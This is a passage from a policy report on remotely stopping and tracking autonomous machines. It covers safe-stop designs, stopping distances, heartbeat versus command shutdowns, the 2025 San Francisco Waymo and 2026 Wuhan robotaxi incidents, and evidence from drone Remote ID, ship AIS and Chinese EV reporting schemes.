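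A humanoid can't always stop safely the moment the order arrives. If it is in mid-stride with a heavy box, it may have to take another step first. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that estimates, from the robot's current state, whether a controlled stop will succeed. If success looks unlikely, the robot switches to damping, in which its joints resist movement so that it falls less violently.

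Mechanical locks are another option. Satyress, a Californian company, is developing a four-legged rescue robot with fail-safe brakes and pins intended to immobilise it if a system fails, and air tanks that a bystander can pierce to stop it (ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026)). The robot isn't meant to be autonomous, but autonomous machines could use the same parts. Locked joints should keep a robot standing if it has four feet on the ground, but a biped that locked up in mid-stride would fall over.

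A regulator could start from a list like this one:

| Machine | If the power just goes | Safe stop | If it can't manage that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Rolls on, or brakes in its lane | Leave the traffic, park, unlock the doors | Halt in the lane with hazard lights on, but outside tunnels and off railway crossings |
| Delivery robot | Stops where it is, perhaps on a crossing | Finish crossing, then wait at the edge of the pavement | Stop, flash a light and release the wheels so that people can push it |
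| Drone with rotors | Falls | Land at the nearest clear site | Descend slowly, or open a parachute |
| Humanoid | Topples | Put down its load, kneel or sit, then lock the joints | Sink to the ground with the joints resisting |
| Ship | Drifts | Leave the shipping lane, then anchor or hold position | Drift with warning lights and a radio alert |
| Tractor | Stops, while its implement may keep spinning | Stop and lower the implement, then park | Halt in the field |

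### From the order to a standstill

A stop command goes through five stages. If a stage fails before or during execution, the machine may keep moving, and without confirmation nobody at a distance can tell whether it has stopped.

1. **Authority.** Somebody entitled to stop the machine decides to do so. The order identifies the machine and specifies the action, the deadline and the time at which the order expires.
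2. **Authentication.** The server signs and numbers the order, just as the tracker does with its reports, and the tracker checks it before acting.
3. **Delivery.** The order travels by mobile network, satellite or broadcast radio, and the server repeats it until the tracker acknowledges it.
4. **Execution.** The machine makes its safe stop.
5. **Confirmation.** The tracker reports that the machine has stopped and where, using its own motion sensor.

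San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 shows how delivery can fail even when the other stages pose no problem. Firefighters were on their way to a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m., and the city sent Waymo and other companies two electronic messages to keep their cars away, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher rang the company's hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. At 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, and he kept sending locations over the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). A signed order sent straight to the car's tracker would have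 avoided the hotline, but it would have had to tell the car to clear the road, because an order to stop would not have helped.

Carrying out a remote stop is difficult because the main computer has to park the car, and that computer may be the part that has failed. A two-stage stop mostly solves this problem. The tracker first signals the main computer to make a safe stop and starts a timer. If the computer is working, it parks the car and the tracker only confirms the stop. If the car is still moving when the timer runs out, the interlock cuts the drive power and applies the brakes.

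A hijacked computer can do damage before the deadline. In 30 seconds at 15 m/s, a car covers 450 metres. If the motor electronics cap its speed at 5 m/s during that time, it covers about 150 metres. The sender should also be able to set the deadline, because a robotaxi with an expired permit can be given ten minutes to park, while a car heading for a crowd may need to stop immediately.

The second stage is harder to build for a drone, since an interlock can't land it. The drone would need a parachute or a second, very simple flight controller that can only descend, and either one would use some of its payload capacity.

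### How far the machine travels first

Suppose a machine is moving at speed v, the order takes a time t to reach the brakes, and the brakes then slow the machine at a steady rate a. It covers vt before braking starts. Braking lasts for v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The total is

d = vt + v²/2a.

A car moving at 15 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² after a 2-second delay travels 15 × 2 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 30 + 37.5 = 67.5 metres before it stops.

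| | Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 1.5 m/s | 2 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.8 m |
| Car in town | 15 m/s | 2 s | 3 m/s² | 67.5 m |
| The same car, braking harder | 15 m/s | 2 s | 6 m/s² | 48.8 m |
| The same car, slower network | 15 m/s | 10 s | 3 m/s² | 187.5 m |
| Car on a motorway | 30 m/s | 2 s | 3 m/s² | 210 m |

Braking twice as hard saves less than 19 metres and makes a rear-end collision more likely. Cutting the delay before braking from ten seconds to two saves 120 metres. Slowing the car beforehand helps more than either, because doubling the speed roughly triples the stopping distance.

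The two seconds begin when somebody sends the order, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem, decide what to do, or find a place to park. An officer looking at a map with a one-minute reporting interval may see a position 900 metres behind the car, so nobody could reliably use such a map to halt a car just short of a collapsed bridge. Sending the tracker a boundary to compare with its current position would be better.

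### Stopping on command, or when the signal is lost

A system that stops only on command leaves the machine running until an order arrives. A heartbeat system stops it when the server's signal is lost. The two go wrong in opposite circumstances:

| | Stop on command | Stop on loss of heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails and the machine is working properly | Carries on, as it should | Stops wrongly |
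| The link fails and the machine is dangerous | Carries on wrongly | Stops, as it should |

Both can also stop a healthy machine if somebody sends a mistaken order or cuts off the heartbeat on purpose.

In a large fleet, even rare false stops can happen every day. If each machine in a fleet of 100,000 loses its heartbeat signal and stops wrongly once every ten years, the fleet has 10,000 false stops a year, or about 27 a day. To reduce that to one a day, each machine would have to average 274 years between false stops.

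Suppose that 100 machines in the same fleet become dangerous each year and stop responding to their own software, as in the earlier example of computer failures. If the radio link is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, a command system misses one of the 100. The heartbeat would therefore cause 10,000 false stops to catch one more dangerous machine, which is not worthwhile if each stop blocks a road. The heartbeat is more useful against hijackers, because a competent one will jam the link every time and a command system will miss every case.

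A machine that loses the heartbeat should therefore do something milder than stop immediately, such as slow down, and then park if the link doesn't return. An immediate stop can be reserved for a signed command, or for a machine that loses its link and also behaves strangely.

A few recovery crews could handle twenty-seven false stops a day if they were spread over a country. But link failures tend to affect many machines in one place at the same time, as happened in Wuhan.

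### Wuhan, March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving calls about driverless taxis blocking the roads (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped (Reuters, 2026).

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a review the news site ifeng published 100 days after Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped because they lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform. The loss triggered the cars' minimal risk routine, which stopped them where they were, including on the city's ring roads. The police said only that a system failure was likely, and Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). If ifeng's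 account is right, the cars behaved as designed when the link failed.

The police reported no injuries, but several cars rear-ended the stationary taxis. One passenger spent nearly two hours stuck on an elevated road, and the traffic police had to rescue people Baidu's staff hadn't reached. Another passenger, whose account FintecDaily repeats, saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, and an agent on the emergency line told the passenger to get out. The door opened normally. Unlocked doors don't make up for a bad stopping place, though, because getting out is reasonable on a side street but dangerous on a ring road.

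Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. Regulators then stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles nationwide, so companies couldn't add robotaxis, begin new tests or expand to new cities, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that permits were available again by late July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, about four months after the failure, but only in outlying districts.

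The ifeng review also describes a draft of China's new driving standard, completed in June. Under the draft, a vehicle with an unstable connection or no remote help must use its onboard systems to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. A heartbeat should follow the same rule. The tracker can signal to the car that the link is lost, but the car should then drive itself out of traffic.

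### San Francisco, December 2025

The stoppages during San Francisco's power cut came instead from a backlog of requests to remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, most of them without trouble, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At around 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had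 other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's records show how the other stops could cause harm. A Waymo car blocked crews arriving at the substation fire that had caused the power cut, and firefighters had to move it. Another delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. One public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stalled car. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. SFMTA counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks its staff were too busy to record many others. It also cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

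Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, but cars already stuck at junctions had to wait for help. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has called for extra permits for large fleets, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He blamed the stoppage more on management than on the driving software, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

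An earthquake might also disable the radio links. The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so a remote order might not have reached every car.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. At a hearing in March 2026, it apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. The alarm should help with another power cut, but without the staffing figures, the city can't judge how the company would cope with a different kind of emergency.

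Waymo's cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes how crowds leaving a firework display near the Golden Gate Bridge trapped them. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed. One caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was hurt. No communications link had failed, and nobody had ordered the cars to stop. The incident matters for remote shutdown because parking takes energy, and a car that has waited for hours with its computer running may have too little left to get out of the way. A tracker could report the remaining charge along with the position, so that the order to park could go out before the charge got too low.

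### Doing less than a full shutdown

Several of these problems called for something narrower than a stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper by researchers at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, sorts the options for AI systems in general by intervention level, owner and action. The intervention level is the part of the system where somebody steps in, from the chips and power supply to the software and network connections. The intervention owner has technical control at that level and can carry out an order. The intervention action is what the owner does. At the infrastructure level, for example, the owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions may cause more disruption to people and systems not involved in the incident.

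For machines that move, the actions could run from a speed limit to a fleet shutdown:

| Response | When it fits | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A weak link or a doubtful sensor | Journeys take longer |
| Stay inside or outside an area | A fire, a police operation, a crowded event | Trips through that area |
| Park | A dangerous fault in one machine | One journey, and perhaps a stranded passenger |
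| Lock | A theft, or a fault that nobody has repaired | Use of the machine until somebody releases it |
| Shut down a fleet | A dangerous fault in software that all the machines share | The whole service, and possibly the roads |

California already uses some of the milder responses. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to move a car manually. The department can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it operates. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle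 regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

These orders go to the company, which passes them on to its cars. They let officials restrict where cars go, but they don't give officials their own shutdown command or require hardware that would still work if the company lost contact with a car. They would probably be enough for a fire on Grant Avenue, if the company met the deadlines.

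A speed limit is the easiest response to reverse and usually the least harmful, but on a motorway a car slowed to walking pace is an obstacle. Under an area limit, the tracker should keep machines from entering the closed area but let those already inside leave. A rule that simply bans motors from running there would strand machines in the place that fire crews want clear.

A machine should be locked only after it has parked. Once locked, it won't restart until it receives a signed release, so if it stopped in a bad place, somebody has to move it by hand. Emergency crews need a manual release for this, but a thief could use it too. A release that allows only walking pace would let firefighters push a car aside while keeping a thief from getting away quickly.

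The order of these steps matters even more for a whole fleet. In San Francisco, recovery staff had to fetch at most a few dozen cars. If a shutdown order had locked all 829 in the traffic lanes, ten crews, each clearing one car an hour, would have needed 83 hours to clear the streets. The stalled robotaxis also blocked one another, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so somebody may have to decide which car moves first. A fleet order should therefore park the machines in groups, starting with those on routes that emergency vehicles need, and lock each one only after its tracker has confirmed its position.

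Some faults don't leave that much time. If an intruder has taken over the shared software and is steering cars at people, the cars can't be trusted to park, and the interlocks have to brake them in their lanes even though this blocks roads. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that broader and more disruptive action may be justified when an incident is large enough.

One suggestion is that anyone issuing an order first work out where the incident comes from, which effective action would be least disruptive, who can carry it out and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Officials can settle much of this before an emergency. A register linking each machine to its software version and its operator's emergency contact would let them look up who can act and how to reach them, and regular drills would test whether those contacts respond.

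Restarting also needs a plan. If a server fault stops 1,000 cars and they all restart when the heartbeat returns, they may jam the same roads again, and the fault may still be there. The server can first release a few cars on quiet streets, check that they respond to a test stop, and then release the rest in batches.

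## What has compulsory tracking achieved for drones, ships and cars?

Governments already require many drones, ships and cars to report their positions while they operate. None of the four schemes below lets the authorities stop a vehicle remotely, so the schemes provide evidence only about tracking.

| | How often it sends a position | Who receives it | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drones (Remote ID) | Every second | Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver | Nobody lawfully, but the equipment only has to make tampering harder |
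| Merchant ships (AIS) | Every 2 to 10 seconds under way | Other ships, shore stations and satellites | The crew, lawfully if broadcasting endangers the ship |
| Fishing boats (VMS) | Usually every hour or two | Fisheries authorities | Nobody lawfully |
| Electric vehicles in China | At least every 30 seconds | The manufacturer, then the government | The driver has no switch |

Reports an hour or two apart are too infrequent to count as real-time tracking. The other three schemes send positions often enough, but the American drone rule doesn't require anyone to receive them.

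### What an American drone has to broadcast

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, calls its scheme Remote ID. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) lets pilots comply in three ways. They can fly a drone with the equipment built in, attach a broadcast module to an older one, or fly without either in an approved area while keeping the drone in sight.

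A drone with built-in equipment broadcasts its identity, position, altitude and speed, its pilot's position, the time, and any emergency. An add-on module broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's position. The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least one message a second, on frequencies that ordinary phones can receive. The drone's position must be accurate to within 100 feet (30 metres) 95% of the time.

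Much like an interlock, a drone's built-in equipment must prevent takeoff unless it is broadcasting, and the drone must test it before each flight. If the broadcast fails in the air, the drone only has to warn the pilot. eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, the online text of the operating rules, requires the pilot to land as soon as practicable. It is sensible to block only takeoff, because cutting a drone's motors in flight is unsafe. An add-on module only has to test itself and report the result to the pilot, so the drone can still take off if the module is dead.

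The tampering provision is weaker. Manufacturers must design the drone in a way that "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with Remote ID, but the regulation doesn't specify what tools the person has or how long the equipment must resist tampering. The FAA has applied the provision, though. One industry standard masked certain settings from users, and the FAA accepted it only with additions because it decided that masking didn't adequately ensure tamper resistance. Even so, the regulation doesn't require a separate processor or power supply, so Remote ID is not an independent tracker.

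The FAA originally proposed that drones also send their data over the internet to a service company, but dropped this after public opposition and technical difficulties. It argued that broadcasting was cheaper, worked without an internet connection and was less vulnerable to a widespread failure. But a broadcast leaves no record unless a receiver is in range. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a university research group for the FAA, gives its receiver supplier's estimate of that range as about 5.6 km in urban areas and 13 km in rural ones. At the urban range, about ten receivers would in theory cover Indianapolis, so equipping one city needn't be expensive. However, ASSURE found no consolidated network of receivers, and concluded that this hinders both enforcement and real-time assessment of risks in the air.

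The FAA bans most drones from the system that airliners use to broadcast their positions, because large numbers of drones could overload the frequencies and stop ground receivers from detecting aircraft with people on board. Street robots would probably need their own channel for the same reason.

### European and Chinese drone rules

The EU's drone regulations also rely mainly on a local broadcast. Since January 2024, most drones over 250 grams sold with a European class label have had to broadcast their position and serial number, the operator's registration number, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Home-built drones flown under the rules for low-risk flights are exempt. In designated zones called U-space, drones must also report over a network, so that a service provider can see traffic beyond the range of a local receiver.

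China requires the national reporting that the FAA dropped. Under a regulation in force since January 2024, all but the smallest drones must send identification data to a government platform during flight, and small drones must also broadcast it locally. Compulsory technical standards for registration, activation and identification in flight were due to take effect in May 2026. As written, the Chinese rules are closer to the proposal than the American rule is, because the authorities don't need a receiver near the drone. They provide for identification and tracking, but not for a remote shutdown command that the drone's own software can't block.

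### How many drones comply?

American drone pilots had to comply with the Remote ID rule from 16 September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcement for six months because modules were scarce and it had not finished processing applications for approved flying areas. By April 2025, according to ASSURE, half of non-recreational registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, or about 40% overall.

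These figures don't show whether the equipment worked. They aren't shares of all drones either, because a hobbyist can register several drones under one number and some pilots don't register at all. A drone without the equipment may also be flying legally in an approved area.

In December 2025, the aviation law practice Rupprecht Law compared the serial numbers of registered drones from four makers with the FAA's list of compliant equipment, and 4,612 of 7,459 registrations (62%) appeared not to comply. Jonathan Rupprecht, who runs the practice, chose makers he deals with every day and searched only one of the two registration systems, so the figure can't be applied to American drones in general. He also suspects that many owners entered the airframe's number instead of the Remote ID number. That would be a paperwork mistake, but a serious one, because police who picked up the broadcast might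 not be able to match it to an owner.

### What can the police do with the broadcasts?

The pilot's position is probably the most useful part of the message. An officer with a suitable receiver can use it to find the pilot while the drone is still in the air, without looking anything up. Finding out who owns a drone that has already left takes longer, because the FAA doesn't make its register of owners public.

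*Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that state, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. GAO interviewed 23 police and industry groups chosen for their involvement or on others' recommendation, so their answers may not be typical. One large city police force had expected direct access to drone owners' details once the rule applied, but didn't get it.

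To identify a drone's owner, police had to ask one of the FAA's 25 liaison agents, who also worked on drug and aviation smuggling cases. The agents typically answered within 48 hours, which all seven police agencies that GAO asked about this considered too slow to help during an incident. By comparison, most of the flights that ASSURE's receivers recorded lasted under 35 minutes.

Access has improved since then. GAO reports that by January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users retrieve registration data. In March 2026 the FAA demonstrated an app to police at a public safety conference in Virginia. GAO accepted the demonstration as fulfilling its recommendation to help the police, which is evidence that a usable tool exists but not that patrol officers have it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part in the interface and has no direct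 access to the data. A separate app from the Department of Homeland Security was expected to be finished in August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation to plan the app's release as open. For live networked data, the FAA is waiting for its coming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight.

Officers have also been unsure which detection equipment they may use. *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department clarified on 3 December 2026 which technologies are compatible with surveillance laws, but that the approved methods of stopping a drone remained limited. Police who know a drone's exact location may still have no lawful way to bring it down, nearly six years after the Remote ID rule.

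### AIS and the monitoring of fishing boats

Ships have carried the automatic identification system (AIS) for more than twenty years. The international convention on safety at sea requires it on passenger ships and larger cargo ships, and each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed. AIS began as a way to avoid collisions, and other ships use the signal to keep clear. Satellites can also pick it up far from land. International guidelines let a captain switch it off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for instance in waters with pirates.

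AIS rules for fishing boats vary by country and boat size. Many boats must also carry a vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports their position by satellite to a fisheries authority. European rules have long required boats of 12 metres or more to report at least every two hours, in which time a boat doing 10 knots covers 37 km. Two-hourly reports are too infrequent for a rescue, but they can show that a boat has spent a night in closed waters.

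A boat can't lawfully disable its VMS, and competing boats can't receive the messages it sends. However, governments guard the data closely. When a boat enters another country's waters, that country may not be able to see the boat's reports, because they go to the boat's own government. Outside researchers also struggle to get the data, so the best evidence on how well tracking works at sea comes from AIS.

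### Boats that go silent

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, set out to measure how often fishing crews turn AIS off. They used over 3.7 billion messages from fishing boats between 2017 and 2019. A gap in the messages doesn't prove much by itself, since crowded waters cause interference and there isn't always a satellite overhead. They therefore applied four filters:

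1. The gap lasted at least 12 hours.
2. It began more than 50 nautical miles (93 km) from shore.
3. Satellites normally received more than ten positions a day from each boat in that area.
4. The boat had been transmitting steadily, with at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before the gap.

This left 55,368 suspected cases, involving 5,269 boats under 101 flags. These gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the fishing fleet's time at sea in the study area. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of any one gap. The hidden share was up to 21% for boats that net tuna with purse seines, but no more than 5% for those that trail long lines of hooks.

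When Welch and colleagues tested their method on gaps whose cause was known, 86% of those it flagged were deliberate. If the same held for the whole dataset, about 7,800 of the 55,368 cases would not be deliberate. The method also misses some deliberate gaps, because its filters exclude every short gap and every gap close to shore.

The researchers then compared where boats went silent with where they fished. The best overall predictor of silences was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, to which fishing boats can transfer their catch. Such transfers may be legal, but they can also disguise where fish came from. Silences also peaked around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. In and around disputed zones, they were twice as common as expected from the amount of fishing there. One boat, the *Oyang 77*, went silent nine times beside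 Argentina's zone before the coastguard caught it and authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside it.

But crews also had lawful motives. Tuna boats stopped broadcasting their positions near pirates. American trawlers did the same off Alaska, in one of the most closely managed fisheries in the world, probably to hide good fishing grounds from rivals. Their VMS was still reporting to the American authorities.

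*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (2024) attributes only 11% to 16% of the fishing activity that AIS missed to deliberate disabling, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. Using filters like the four above, a robot regulator could first investigate machines that had reported reliably all morning and then stopped transmitting in a street with good reception.

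### Boats that were never visible

Welch and colleagues looked for boats switching off AIS, so they could not count boats that never carried it. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for such boats in images from radar satellites, which can detect ships at night and through cloud. The images dated from 2017 to 2021 and covered just over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Software detected vessels 23.1 million times and classified each one as fishing or not. The researchers then compared these detections with 53 billion AIS positions to check whether a known vessel was at the same spot.

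Of the industrial fishing boats that the radar detected, 72% to 76% did not match any known vessel, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers. AIS data alone had also wrongly suggested that Europe and Asia fished about equally, but Asia had 70% of the fishing boats that the radar detected.

The vessels that weren't publicly tracked were not necessarily operating illegally. Many of these boats were not required to carry AIS, and some may have been reporting to their governments by VMS. Most of the cargo and energy vessels missing from the data were in areas where satellites receive AIS poorly, so they may have been broadcasting. The radar detected more than 90% of ships at least 50 metres long but only a little over 70% of 25-metre boats, and the software sometimes confused fishing boats with other vessels.

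The two studies measured different things. Welch and colleagues found that boats already using AIS hid 6% of their activity by deliberately switching it off far from shore. Paolo and colleagues counted every large boat in coastal waters, including those that had never used AIS, and found that about 75% were hidden. Exemptions, patchy adoption and poor reception therefore seem to leave much larger gaps than deliberate switching off. Similarly, most American drone registrations in 2025 listed no Remote ID equipment. A robot law that exempted older models or small operators could miss most robots, even if it required expensive seals and tamper alarms.

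### Newer counts from protected waters

Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 applied the same satellite methods to marine protected areas and seem at first to disagree. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Public tracking missed 67% of the vessel detections, and 80% in the category with the strictest aims. Adding the missing boats raised the estimate of fishing effort by 28%. Effort is measured in hours fished per square kilometre, so it doesn't have to rise in line with the number of detections.

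Even in the European Union, which requires AIS on fishing boats longer than 15 metres, two-thirds of the boats that radar picked up escaped public tracking, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*. Some of the boats may have been close to the 15-metre limit, but size seems unlikely to explain such a large share.

In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) looked only at areas that ban industrial fishing outright. Members of the team put the number of these areas at nearly 1,400 in an article for The Invading Sea. On average, the team found one fishing boat per 20,000 square kilometres, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters.

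The two results are compatible, because many protected areas allow industrial fishing, and a high share of the boats in an area can be untracked even when there are very few boats. But neither result shows that tracking kept boats away. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more for the presence of fishing boats than its category of protection, so some areas may have few boats because they are far from port.

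Outside observation can also clear people of suspicion. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combined radar and AIS data over almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. It found almost no activity in the waters of French Polynesia and Kiribati that it covered, and so no sign of a large hidden fleet there. AIS alone couldn't have shown this, because an area full of boats that weren't broadcasting would have looked just as empty.

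### Electric cars in China

Of the four schemes, China's for electric vehicles comes closest to giving the government a live feed. Since 2017 manufacturers have had to monitor new electric vehicles and pass data on. The 2016 version of the national standard, GB/T 32960, covers position, speed, mileage, charge, fault alarms, and the battery's voltage, current, and highest and lowest temperatures. Each vehicle reports at least every 30 seconds to its manufacturer, which forwards the data to government platforms, including a national one at the Beijing Institute of Technology. After the most serious kind of alarm, the vehicle must supply second-by-second data from 30 seconds before the fault to 30 seconds after it.

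China had more than 30 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles at the end of 2024, although some of the older ones may not report. The scheme shows that a government can collect frequent position data from a very large fleet when manufacturers fit the equipment in the factory. American drone owners, by contrast, had to retrofit modules or replace their drones, and many did neither.

However, the reporting unit takes much of its data from the vehicle's own computers, and no interlock stops the vehicle if the unit fails. The data also passes through the manufacturer, which doesn't always benefit from accurate reports. China has used the scheme to check subsidy claims, and for some commercial vehicles it paid the maker only after the vehicle had driven a minimum distance, so the maker could gain from a report that a parked van had been driving.

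Tracking could improve safety more directly for cars than for drones or ships, provided the car reports battery data and not just its position. A battery may show unusual temperatures or voltages before it catches fire, so the maker can warn the driver, or recall the model if other cars show the same pattern. Even without a warning, the last readings can help investigators establish how a fire began.

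No published study seems to isolate the effect of the reporting duty on fires or crashes. Such a study would be difficult because the duty applied to new vehicles nationwide, so there was no similar group of Chinese cars without it to use for comparison. Battery designs and safety standards also changed over the same years, so even a large fall in the rate of fires wouldn't show that the reporting had caused it.

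### Investigating harm and preventing it

Tracking has helped people find out what happened. ASSURE's receivers recorded the path and altitude of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis, whereas the Goodwood investigators had to rely on video. At sea, AIS records have exposed illegal fishing, and in the case of the *Oyang 77*, the repeated gaps in its records were also informative.

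There is much less evidence that tracking prevents harm. ASSURE collected its drone flight data after the Remote ID rule had taken effect, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. The receivers also detected only drones that were broadcasting. Some of those flew above the 400-foot limit, which suggests that being visible didn't deter every pilot, though a few may have had permission or not known the limit. GAO examined whether police could use the data, not whether accidents fell. No published study seems to compare drone accidents or illegal flights with and without Remote ID.

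A restriction built into the machine can act before any harm occurs. DJI, which made most of the drones that ASSURE detected, used to block its drones from flying into restricted airspace but has removed that feature. ASSURE warns that more drones may now enter controlled airspace and fly over protected sites. Remote ID can help police find the pilot afterwards, but it doesn't stop the drone. DJI was able to remove the block on its own, whereas a company couldn't do that with a condition of its operating permit.

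AIS was designed to prevent collisions, and it works because a crew that sees another ship's course on a screen can turn away in time. Police who get an owner's name two days after an incident are too late to prevent it. For a street robot, the equivalent of the crew would be a driver or another machine that receives the robot's position in time to brake, or an operator who sees that it has left its permitted area.

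How far the experience with human operators applies to autonomous machines depends on who has a reason to evade tracking. Fishing crews hid good fishing grounds, border crossings and transfers of catch. With a delivery robot, the motive would lie with the owner, who may want to hide that the robot is operating outside its permitted zone or has caused an accident. Factory-fitted trackers would make that harder, though they wouldn't reveal a robot that had never been registered.

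A city could look for those robots much as Paolo and colleagues looked for boats. Suppose cameras at a sample of junctions record 200 delivery robots in a week, and tracker reports account for 150 of them. Inspectors can then find out how many of the other 50 were exempt, faulty, out of coverage or deliberately silent. Without an outside count like this, a regulator would not know how many robots had no tracker, even if every tracker reported perfectly.

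A country could measure whether trackers prevent injuries by requiring them in some cities a year before others and comparing the two groups. If each group normally had ten injuries a year, a difference of four or five could easily be chance, so the trial would need large fleets or several years. The country could get results sooner by measuring how long operators take to remove stalled robots or how often robots enter closed streets, because these problems are more common than injuries.

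## At what share of deployment should the duty begin?

The share that decides when the tracking and shutdown duty begins is a simple fraction:

share = autonomous machines / all machines in the class or area

In a class of 1,000,000 cars, a 5% threshold is 50,000 driverless cars. But the formula doesn't specify which machines to count or where the area ends.

### What should the law count?

A hypothetical city has 400,000 registered vehicles, of which 2,000 are robotaxis. At a typical moment, people are driving 5% of the other vehicles, while 70% of the robotaxis are moving. A robotaxi covers 250 km a day and an ordinary vehicle 30 km. The city used to have 10,000 taxi drivers, and robotaxis have replaced 3,000 of them.

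| What the law counts | Autonomous | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles registered | 2,000 | 400,000 | 0.5% |
| Vehicles on the road at a typical moment | 1,400 | 21,300 | 6.6% |
| Kilometres driven per day | 500,000 | 12.4 million | 4.0% |
| Taxi drivers replaced | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% |

A 5% threshold would already have been reached if the law counted vehicles on the road or drivers replaced, but not if it counted registrations or distance. Registrations are the easiest to count, but distance is a better guide to the number of crashes, and the number of vehicles on the road is a better guide to the risk of blocked streets.

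The number of workers replaced is a poor measure of safety. It comes from the debate about jobs. According to Slashdot's *Europe calls for mandatory kill switches on robots*, the European Parliament's draft report on robots recommended taxes or social security contributions if robots replaced workers "in large numbers", but gave no figure.

The formula hardly works for humanoids, because nearly all of them choose some of their own actions and the share is therefore close to 100% from the first sale. Sidewalk delivery robots have the same problem unless the class also includes the vans and bicycles that do similar work.

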